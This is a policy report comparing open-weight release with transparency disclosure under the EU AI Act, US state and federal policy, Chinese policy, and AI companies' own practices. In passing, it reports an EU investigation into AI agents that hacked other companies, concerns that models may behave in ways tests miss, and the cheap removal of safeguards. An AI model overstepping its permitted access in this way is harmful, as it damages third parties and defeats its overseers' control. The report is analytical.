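A model's weights contain no information about the company's internal oversight. The Index covers whether anyone reviews a model before its release and whether the company has a policy to protect whistleblowers. Two companies could release identical files after very different reviews, or after none. Outsiders can learn about the review only from the company, its staff or an investigator.

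Outsiders can estimate how much computation the final training run required from the model's size and the amount of training data, but to work out its energy use, they also need to know about the hardware and the data centre. Ten of the 13 companies, including AI21 Labs, Alibaba and DeepSeek, disclosed none of the key environmental information. Meta reported 1,999 tonnes of greenhouse gases from training Llama 4, or zero after counting its purchases of renewable energy, and outsiders could not have found either figure in the weights.

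Even a good estimate of the final training run would leave out most of the work of developing a model. IBM said its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 cost about $10 million, of which only $2 million went to the final run before fine-tuning. The rest went to processing data ($4 million), experiments to choose training settings ($2 million), and fine-tuning and related experiments ($2 million).

### The limits of counting disclosures

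Counting disclosures treats them all as equally important. Every company in the Stanford study got a point for publishing terms of use and another for a log of changes to its model. Only four companies got a point for publishing evaluations of their model's risks at the time of release. A company that withholds its risk evaluations can therefore make up the lost point by publishing a routine legal document.

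Different people would also weight the criteria differently, as Kalra (2025) argues in *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains*, on the European index's website. Researchers who want to reproduce a model need its code and data, whereas musicians mainly want to know whose work it was trained on. A total score may mislead both groups.

A single point can also cover very different disclosures. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, explains that the European index accepts any of four kinds of information about training data: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method or the full dataset. A songwriter could use the list of sources to look for their work, but a developer who wanted to train a new model would need the dataset.

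Finer scales can help. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* grades each part of a release from 0 to 3. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin uses 242 questions to assess the quality of a single published summary of training data. But more detailed grading takes longer and requires more judgement, which gives companies more to dispute.

The scores also partly measure how much effort companies put into reporting. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the researchers' examples, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points during the reply stage. The information is still useful, but a less diligent company with the same practices would have scored lower. The researchers' own searches were also incomplete. For the six companies that didn't write reports, their AI agent found extra information on an average of 13 indicators per company but missed information that people had found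 on eight. Errors of this size matter because the open developers lead by only four points when IBM is excluded.

Rankings can change even when the model stays the same. The European Open Source AI Index ranked DeepSeek V3.2 28th in December 2025 and 74th in August 2026, and listed the same base model both times. New entries account for few of the 46 places it fell, so the editors probably reassessed the evidence or changed how they scored it.

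Both projects publish the reasons for their scores, so readers can check individual judgements. This is particularly useful for IBM's score of 95, because the Stanford centre behind the Index has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose these partnerships and say they didn't affect the results.

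## When does the law accept open release in place of disclosure?

The European Union accepts open release in place of disclosure only for models without systemic risk, and it waives only documents that regulators and business customers would otherwise receive. California and New York make no such exception. The US federal government and the Chinese government favour open models mainly for economic and strategic reasons, and officials in both countries have begun to worry about security.

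### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the main duties of a developer:

- (a) Keep technical documentation about the model, including how the developer trained and tested it, and give it to the authorities on request.
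- (b) Give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits and to comply with the Act themselves.
- (c) Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting opt-outs from rights holders.
- (d) Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content.

Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act exempts developers from the duties in Article 53(1)(a) and (b) if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and usage. Under Article 54, developers outside the EU that meet the same conditions don't have to appoint a representative in the EU. Neither exemption applies to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

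Of the four duties, only the training summary informs the public. Officials must keep the technical documentation confidential, and the other documents go to business customers. When a developer uses the exemption, the public loses nothing it was entitled to see and gains a model it can examine. Regulators and the companies that build on the model may end up with less information.

The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two reasons for the exemption. One is industrial policy, since open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. The other comes from Recital 102, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, under which these models "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness". This is nearly the opposite of the OECD's position that transparency doesn't generally extend to source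 code and datasets.

The European Commission's *Recital 104* page calls these models transparent, but adds that open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the training data or about how the developer complied with copyright law. That is why duties (c) and (d) remain. This reasoning is sensible because it depends on whether a release reveals the particular thing people need to know. But the Act doesn't apply it consistently. The exemption covers how much energy a model's training used and why its developer made particular design choices, which the model's weights don't reveal either.

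inno3, a French consultancy, objects that the Act's definition of open source guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to reproduce the model. It also expects the definition to encourage open-washing by companies whose licences restrict use. The complaint about data is correct. The guidelines have since dealt with much of the complaint about licences, at least on paper.

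### Conditions on the licence, payment and information

According to the guidelines, the licence must let people obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. If any of these rights is missing, the developer loses the exemption. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses, or requires extra permission once a product has more than a certain number of users.

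A licence can still require credit for the original developer, or require people to share modified versions on the same terms. The developer can verify users' identities for security, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

The guidelines are less clear about restrictions on how people use the model. One paragraph allows no restrictions on use except those on attribution and redistribution. A later one allows specific safety terms where a use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users. The later paragraph would probably allow a ban on designing biological weapons but not a ban on building rival products, since the latter protects the developer and not the public.

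This makes the Commission's standard more lenient than the Open Source AI Definition. The Apertus models' acceptable-use policy, for example, could be compatible with the EU exemption if its restrictions are narrow enough. The Commission also requires much less information about training data than the definition does.

The developer can't charge for the model. The European Commission's *Recital 103* page excludes components that developers provide for a price "or otherwise monetised", including through technical support. Taken literally, this could exclude a company that gives away a model and sells optional help with it, but the guidelines allow a company to sell support, extensions or a premium version as long as people can use the free model without them. The company loses the exemption if the model doesn't work without the paid service, if academics get the model free but businesses pay,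 or if people can use it only on the company's own website and have to look at advertisements there.

Collecting personal data can also count as payment. A developer that asks people to register before downloading the model would lose the exemption if it used their details for marketing, but not if it used them only to keep the model secure.

The payment rule has little to do with transparency, because someone who paid €100 to download a model would learn as much from its weights as someone who got it free. The rule makes sense as industrial policy, because free models are more useful to start-ups.

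Under the last condition, the developer must publish a description of at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into other systems. The description has to be clear and specific enough that people can obtain, use, modify and distribute the model. This is in effect information for engineers who want to build with the model, and the Commission doesn't require enough for an auditor to check how the developer tested it.

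The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### What the exempt documents would contain

The Act lists the minimum contents of both sets of documents. The list for authorities is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, and the list for companies that build on a model is in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. The table compares both lists with a typical open-weight release, which includes the weights, configuration files, a licence, a model card and sometimes a technical report.

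| Information | Who would receive it | Is it in a typical open-weight release? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, size, and types of input and output | Authorities and business customers | Yes |
| Licence, release date and acceptable uses | Authorities and business customers | Usually |
| How to build the model into other systems | Authorities and business customers | Usually |
| Type and origin of the data, and how the developer cleaned and filtered it | Authorities and business customers | Often only in general terms |
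| Amount of data, how the developer obtained and chose it, and checks for bias | Authorities | Rarely in full |
| Main design choices and the reasons for them | Authorities | Partly, if there is a technical report |
| Computing power and training time | Authorities | Sometimes |
| Energy use | Authorities | Rarely |

The last column is consistent with the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which the open developers other than IBM disclosed far more about the basic facts of their models than about data, computing power or energy.

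Business customers lose fairly little under the exemption. Most of the information Annex XII entitles them to is in the released files, or in the usage information that the exemption requires anyway. The main gap is information about training data. A company that builds software for hospitals, for example, may want to know whether a model was trained on medical records, and where they came from. The public training summary, which is still compulsory, should help, but it's not very detailed. The Commission's template requires the names of large public datasets and of the most heavily scraped websites, but not a list of individual works.

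Authorities lose more information, especially about the developer's reasoning, tests and energy use. They can recover some of it by testing the weights themselves, as the US government's CAISI did with DeepSeek's models. Article 53 also requires exempt developers to cooperate with the authorities, and the Commission can request information. But exempt developers don't have to keep technical documentation, so the records may not exist when an official asks for them.

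The exemption is only one reason regulators know little about these models. Another is that Annex XI doesn't require providers to report how many people use a model, what incidents it has been involved in or who reviewed it before release. Even the provider of a closed model below the systemic-risk threshold could comply with every item on the list without giving officials this information.

### Three models under the Act

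The size of a model's training run largely determines which rules apply. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

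Take a small language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

This total is above the lower threshold and well below the upper one. If the developer offers the model free under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, with a model card that explains its abilities, limits and how to run it, the developer is exempt from duties (a) and (b) but still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. If the model had only 1 billion parameters and were trained on 5 trillion tokens, the total would be 3 × 10^22, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models normally wouldn't apply.

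Suppose the developer releases the same 8-billion-parameter model but adds a licence term requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Meta's Llama licences have a similar term. The guidelines list limits based on the number of users as disqualifying, so the developer has to prepare both sets of documents. If the added term were a narrow ban on using the model to make weapons, the developer could probably keep the exemption.

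Outsiders can learn the same things from these two releases, because the weights and the model card are identical. A rule meant only to ensure transparency would treat them alike. The different treatment makes sense if the exemption is largely a reward for letting others reuse the model, which is the Commission's innovation argument. This treatment also makes it hard to get the exemption by open-washing, since a company that advertises a model as open but limits who can use it still has to do the paperwork.

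The third model is as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Even under the Apache licence, a model of this size loses the exemption unless its developer persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. The developer must then prepare both sets of documents and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative. Its documentation must also describe how it evaluated the model and, where applicable, tried to make it misbehave. All developers of models with systemic risk, open or closed, have other duties, including assessing and reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the models against cyberattacks.

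Recital 104 explains this only briefly, saying that transparency and an open-source licence aren't sufficient reason to exempt a model from the Act's obligations. A better explanation is that many of these obligations require the developer to do work. Publishing the weights lets other people evaluate a model, but it doesn't mean anyone has. The Commission can order a company to recall a model, but that does little about copies people have already downloaded, so it is more important to evaluate the model before release.

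Some of the duties fit open models badly. Guarding weights against theft has little point once anyone can download them, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, ends its security measures for a model when the developer publishes the weights. Parameter count can also be a poor guide to how much computation a model's training took. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) describes Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the world's largest open-source model by parameter count. But many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so training them takes fewer operations than their size suggests.

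### The Digital Omnibus and enforcement

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change the exemption. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are in Article 53. The main changes were to other parts of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual content.

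The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission can't yet hold the original Llama 3.1 to these rules.

Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. He adds that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other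 companies. In late November, the Commission was still questioning both companies about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

These investigations concern the conduct of closed models, so they won't settle how strictly the Commission applies the conditions for open ones. A developer unsure whether its licence qualifies still has little besides the guidelines to rely on.

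### California and New York

California's main AI laws don't exempt open models from disclosure. The training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI, free or paid, that has been offered to Californians since 2022. Developers must post a summary of the training data on their websites, including its sources or owners, its approximate size, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material, and whether they bought or licensed it. The law has exceptions for certain security, aviation and national defence systems, but not for open-source ones.

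AB 2013 would therefore cover all three of the models above. It also covers people who substantially modify a system, including by fine-tuning, so someone who adapts an open-weight model and offers the result to the public may have to describe the data they added. Neither California nor the EU accepts the release of a model's weights in place of a summary of its training data.

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, took effect at the same time. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report with each new model they release, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. All these developers must report critical safety incidents to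 the state, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

SB 53 defines deployment to include letting other people modify or copy a model, so an open release counts as deployment. Open developers therefore have the same reporting duties as closed ones. The law makes a small adjustment for openness, since it requires companies to explain how they protect their weights only when those weights are unreleased.

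The third EU example, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, falls below SB 53's threshold. Its developer would have extensive duties in Europe and none under SB 53, even though only the EU exempts open models. How much a jurisdiction requires of open developers therefore depends as much on its thresholds as on whether it has an exemption.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. She and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It will require large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Universities doing academic research are exempt, but releasing a model openly doesn't exempt its developer.

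California's approach follows the advice of an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened in 2024 after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill that many open-source developers had opposed. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended more public information about how developers acquire data, what safety and security practices they follow, how they test models before release, and what effects the models have afterwards. It also recommended independent evaluations, legal protection for the researchers who conduct them, whistleblower protections, and a system for reporting harm.

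Nearly everything on the group's list concerns a developer's conduct, which people can't learn about from weights, so the group had little reason to recommend that open developers disclose less. Open release helps most with the group's advice on independent evaluation.

### Open models in US federal policy

Federal documents have seldom presented open release as a way for developers to be accountable. In 2023, President Joe Biden asked the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to study powerful models with widely available weights. Its July 2024 report found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

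The NTIA weighed those risks against benefits such as a less concentrated market, a wider range of developers, and the ability to use a model without sending data to another company. Transparency, in the form of the safety research that open weights make possible, was one benefit among several. The report is now mainly of historical interest because it predates DeepSeek's R1 and the change of administration.

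President Donald Trump's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 supports open models more strongly and discusses them in its chapter on innovation. The plan says that start-ups can build on them without depending on a closed provider, and that businesses and governments can use them with sensitive data that they can't send elsewhere. It also argues that American open models could become global standards, which would give them geostrategic value. The plan leaves the decision to release a model to its developer.

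The plan comes closest to a transparency argument when it says that rigorous academic research often needs a model's weights and training data. But it doesn't ask developers to publish their data. Its practical proposals are industrial policy with some support for science. Most would give researchers and start-ups cheaper access to computing power or help small businesses adopt open models.

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report that treats Chinese open-weight models as a security risk (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid billions of dollars to replace. They worry mainly that American companies will come to depend on Chinese developers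 and that the models may behave in ways ordinary tests don't detect. They also warn that, for a few thousand dollars, people can remove the safeguards from a model with strong hacking abilities.

The companies the committees investigated use Chinese models heavily. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them would take six months. Neither company paid the Chinese developers or had a contract with them. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

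The report also argues that open release can make a model's use harder to trace, a point the EU's recitals omit. Anyone can download an open model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. Because the model is free, there may not even be a sales record. Openness can therefore make the model easier to inspect for an engineer who knows which one they have, while the product's customers and regulators don't know that it contains the model.

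The chairs recommend more disclosure. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), their 12 recommendations include a standard for where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components inside a product. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The report is a political document, and part of its evidence is classified, so readers can't check all of it. But renamed models would be hard to trace whichever country they came from.

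The chairs also call for a national effort to build American open-weight models, so they don't oppose open release in general. They treat openness as a security risk when the developer is Chinese and as an industrial strength when it is American, regardless of how much the developer tells the public.

### China's official position

China's government promotes open models mainly as industrial policy. Its central statement, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (China's State Council, 2025), calls for faster adoption of AI across almost the whole economy and for a flourishing open-source ecosystem. It encourages universities to give students credit for open-source contributions and supports projects with international influence.

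Local plans turn this into targets. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *上海市加强开源体系建设实施方案* (2025), a plan for strengthening open source in the city, aims to develop 100 commercial open-source companies and at least 200 good projects by 2027, and to attract more than 3 million developers. Its stated purpose is to help AI and other leading industries compete globally. The city also expects open source to make supply chains more resilient by 2030. Shanghai could meet these targets without any developer explaining how it had tested a model.

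Chinese officials emphasise shared access when they address other countries. The foreign ministry presents open-source models as a way to lower costs for developing countries, according to People's Daily's *China will use AI conference to push inclusive, beneficial AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency, contrasts China's approach with American companies' use of closed models to protect monopolies, and argues that countries can keep control of their data by building on Chinese models. These arguments concern competition and independence, like those in the Beijing AI Principles of 2019.

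The House chairs see the same policy as an attempt to create dependence. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The phrase is revealing, but it is the researchers' rather than the government's, and the chairs chose it to support their case. They also note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer using such a licence would lose its EU exemption.

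Chinese policy has also begun to treat openness as a source of risk. In September 2025, the country's most influential AI standards body published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the new version was partly a response to the worldwide spread of open-source models, and it now covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

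The Chinese government may go further and restrict overseas access to the country's top models. In July 2026, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had discussed restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). Two of Reuters' anonymous sources said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. It was unclear whether any limits would take effect, and Moonshot has since released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

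Legal experts at a roundtable in May 2026 suggested a tiered system, which a journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised. Developers would only have to file a notice before releasing basic open-source tools. More advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay private or within China. Like the EU, these experts would give open developers less freedom as their models become more capable. But the EU asks developers of the most capable open models for more documents and safety work, whereas the Chinese proposal could prevent them from publishing those models at all.

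## How do AI companies' own policies treat open release?

AI companies tend to use "transparency" for whatever they already publish. DeepSeek and the chipmaker Nvidia apply it to open release, while Anthropic and OpenAI apply it mainly to safety reports. Meta called open models more transparent in 2024, but it now defends them as a way to spread power and keeps its strongest models closed. Several American laboratories now also publish research more slowly, partly to protect their products.

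### Meta's changing case for open models

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024, on the day the company released Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the letter is about independence and cost. He wrote that developers could adapt open models with their own data, run them without sending that data to another company, and avoid depending on a supplier that might change its terms. He wanted the same independence for Meta, which had spent years building apps under Apple's rules.

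Zuckerberg also argued in the letter that open models should cause less unintended harm because they are "more transparent and can be widely scrutinized". He added that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so giving them away didn't cut into its revenue as it would for a closed provider. A year earlier, the Open Source Initiative had objected to Meta's use of "open source" for Llama 2 because the company restricted how people could use the model, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*.

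Zuckerberg was more guarded in July 2025. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter about AI that surpasses human abilities, warns of new safety concerns and says the company must be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might release less. In 2026, Meta replaced Llama with a new model family, Muse, and released only some of the models openly.

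| 2026 | Model | How Meta released it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, with an API |
| Early August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at first |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided; Meta wouldn't say whether it would release the weights |
| October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed |
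| 15 October | Muse Spark Open (816 billion parameters) | Open weights, Meta's own licence |

Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised open models from the start. But the largest one Meta has released is an adapted version of Muse Spark 1.2. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes this version and the tools for running and fine-tuning it. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta wants to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, cited security and performance to explain the company's approach.

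The licence for Muse Spark Open is stricter than Muse Glimmer's. According to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), its main conditions are that products using the model must display "Built with Muse", users must agree to an acceptable-use policy, and companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta. The revenue condition would probably disqualify the model from the EU's open-source exemption. That may matter little to Meta, because the exemption does not cover the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

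Meta doesn't always disclose more about a model when it releases the weights. It published an evaluation report for the closed Muse Spark 1.1, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, found the report more detailed than the announcement. The report even covers what happens when two copies of the model talk to each other. For the open-weight model in October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) provides a model card and a report on evaluation methods, but says the full evaluation report will come later.

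Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, because people can run it without the safeguards that surround a hosted model. Outsiders who study the released weights are therefore studying a slightly different model from the one Meta offered as a service. Lambert estimates that the extra training lowered the model's score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index by only about one point, so tests of its abilities may still apply to the hosted version, though tests of what it refuses to do may not.

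Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Zuckerberg published in August 2026, gives the company's current reasons for open release. He argues that advanced AI is safest if many people and organisations have it and can check one another. In his example, one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but trials would be fairer if everyone had one. He presents open source as a way to prevent centralisation and help the United States lead. The essay never uses the word "transparency", but he argues in it that open-source software is more secure because more people can find its flaws.

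Platformer, a technology newsletter, objects that the essay redefines AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the more worrying question is whether anyone can control these systems. The two questions call for different kinds of openness. Widespread access might be enough to stop one company from monopolising AI, but checking whether a model can be controlled requires examining it and seeing how its developer tested it.

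Meta's licence also conflicts with part of the essay. Zuckerberg defends distillation (training one model on another's outputs), arguing that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. But Lambert notes that the conditions on Muse Spark Open extend to its outputs, so developers can't be sure they are free to train other models on them.

### OpenAI's decisions on GPT-2, GPT-4 and gpt-oss

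OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised to share any patents and encourage its researchers to publish. In its 2018 Charter's section on cooperation, OpenAI said it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", but that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The Charter distinguishes publishing research that helps others build AI from publishing research that helps them manage it.

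In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

The delay gave OpenAI time to study the risks with outside researchers. A team at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of generated news articles, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest. OpenAI treated the small difference as one reason to release the full model, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already published their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Withholding the weights therefore had limited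 effect on what others could obtain, but OpenAI published a good deal about the risks during that time.

According to Chatham House, a British think tank, OpenAI was saying by February 2023 that it had been "wrong in our original thinking about openness" and now aimed to "safely share access". The following month, its technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training methods. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but said it planned to share more details with third parties who could help it weigh those concerns against "the scientific value of further transparency".

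Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave unusually direct evidence of a commercial motive for withholding details of GPT-4 when he told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Still, the GPT-3 paper gave the model's size and the mixture of its training data, and OpenAI published a long system card on GPT-4's risks, so Chatham House goes too far when it says that OpenAI provided not even basic documentation of the two models. With GPT-4, OpenAI withheld information that would help a competitor but disclosed much of what it had learned about possible harms.

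In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company might have been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that some of his colleagues disagreed and that a new strategy wasn't the top priority. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma) quotes the "wrong side of history" remark. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 licence, after testing how dangerous people could make them. It published a model card but not the training data.

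OpenAI justified releasing the gpt-oss models mainly as a way to widen access and let people build on American technology. Its one argument that was clearly about scrutiny concerned the reasoning the models write out before they answer. OpenAI had avoided training them to make this text look acceptable, so that researchers could monitor it for signs of deception. Users can read the open models' raw reasoning, whereas OpenAI hid it when it launched o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, and gave competitive advantage as one reason.

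### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's July 2025 proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, would require companies to publish documents, but not weights, code or training data. It would apply only to the largest developers, with suggested thresholds of $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and development. Each would publish a system card for every new model and a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies could redact sensitive details, but it would be illegal for them to lie about whether they were following their frameworks.

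Anthropic's proposal makes no exception for open models, so Anthropic expects developers to make disclosures even if they release their models openly. Anthropic has never released Claude's weights, and its safety policy requires stronger protection against their theft as models become more capable. It does publish safety research, some open-source research tools, and the system prompts for its Claude apps.

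Google keeps its Gemini models closed, but since February 2024 it has published the weights of Gemma, a family of fairly small models that draw on the same research. It introduced Gemma as a contribution to developers and researchers, like earlier Google software that anyone could use. It called Gemma "open" rather than "open source" because the first versions came with terms that prohibited certain uses.

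Google usually uses "transparency" to mean documentation. Its researchers helped invent model cards, and in 2020 it introduced software for producing them as a tool for "model transparency reporting". But it doesn't always publish the cards on time. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025, calling that version experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. Google didn't release the weights either, so during those weeks people had no card or weights to check for risks before using the model.

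### IBM, Nvidia, DeepSeek and Alibaba

IBM releases its Granite models under the Apache 2.0 licence, but its definition of transparency doesn't mention openness. Its 2018 principles require companies to be clear about who trains their AI systems, what data they use and what goes into a system's recommendations. IBM separately argues that open models promote innovation, and it founded the AI Alliance with Meta in 2023 to support them. IBM's business customers may need documentation whether or not they ever open the weights.

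Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, much of their training data, and instructions for training them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that Nemotron gives developers "the transparency and efficiency they need". Huang was addressing developers, so he was talking mostly about technical transparency. Nvidia also gains when more people train and run models, because it sells the chips.

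DeepSeek uses the word "transparency" to describe open release itself. In February 2025 it announced that it would publish five collections of its code, sharing its progress "with full transparency". The code showed engineers how to train and run large models efficiently, but not what data DeepSeek had used or how it had tested its models for harm. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that a closed approach gives only a temporary advantage. He said that open source is more a matter of culture than of business, and that it helps a company attract talented people.

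Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models but has kept some of the strongest, such as Qwen3-Max, for its own services. It sells cloud computing, so it can profit from customers who run the free models on its servers. Lambert observes that other leading open developers use separate agreements with large companies to share the revenue when someone resells access to their models.

### Publishing research

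Publishing research is a separate kind of openness, because a laboratory can describe a method without releasing a model. In 2017, Google researchers published the design of the transformer, which almost all current language models use. Competitors, including OpenAI, built their products on it.

Google has since become more cautious about publishing research. The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff in February 2023 that they would share papers only after the company had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had interviewed seven current and former Google DeepMind researchers, described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also had to persuade more colleagues before they could publish. One researcher said the company had held back a paper that compared Gemini unfavorably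 with GPT-4. Google DeepMind says it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

An embargo on a better training method mainly protects Google from competitors, and the public loses little of what it needs to judge Gemini. But if Google held back an unflattering comparison, it withheld information that people outside the company need to judge the model.

Anthropic said in 2023 that it publishes safety research but generally doesn't publish work on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in the field. Withholding this work also helps the company commercially, so outsiders can't easily tell which reason matters more.

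Meta's main research group, FAIR, was long known for publishing freely. The Information reported in October 2025 that Meta had added another round of review before the group could publish, which upset some of its researchers. In December 2025, Wired reported that an economist had left OpenAI after concluding that the company was growing reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. OpenAI disputed this.

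DeepSeek has moved toward more disclosure. In September 2025 it published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in *Nature*. Reviewers could ask for information that the model's weights didn't contain, and in response DeepSeek added details about its training data and safety tests. It also disclosed that the final stage of training had cost about $294,000.

### Do companies define transparency to suit themselves?

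The table summarises each company's practice and how it has used the word "transparency".

| Company | Publishes | Withholds | Has called transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Weights of some models, model cards, some evaluation reports | Weights of its strongest models, training data | Scrutiny of open models (2024) |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss weights, system cards | Weights of its flagship models, training data | Safety results and technical details |
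| Anthropic | Safety framework, system cards, safety research | Claude's weights, most research on capabilities | Safety frameworks and test results |
| Google | Gemma weights, model cards, many papers | Gemini's weights, some papers for a time | Model cards |
| IBM | Granite weights, information about data | Some training data | Who trained a system and on what data |
| DeepSeek | Weights, technical papers, some code | Training data, most details of safety testing | Publishing code |

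Most of these companies define transparency in ways that require little they would find burdensome, as we would expect if they chose definitions that suit them. Anthropic, which sells access to Claude, leaves model weights out of its definition, while DeepSeek, which gives its weights away, uses "transparency" to mean openness.

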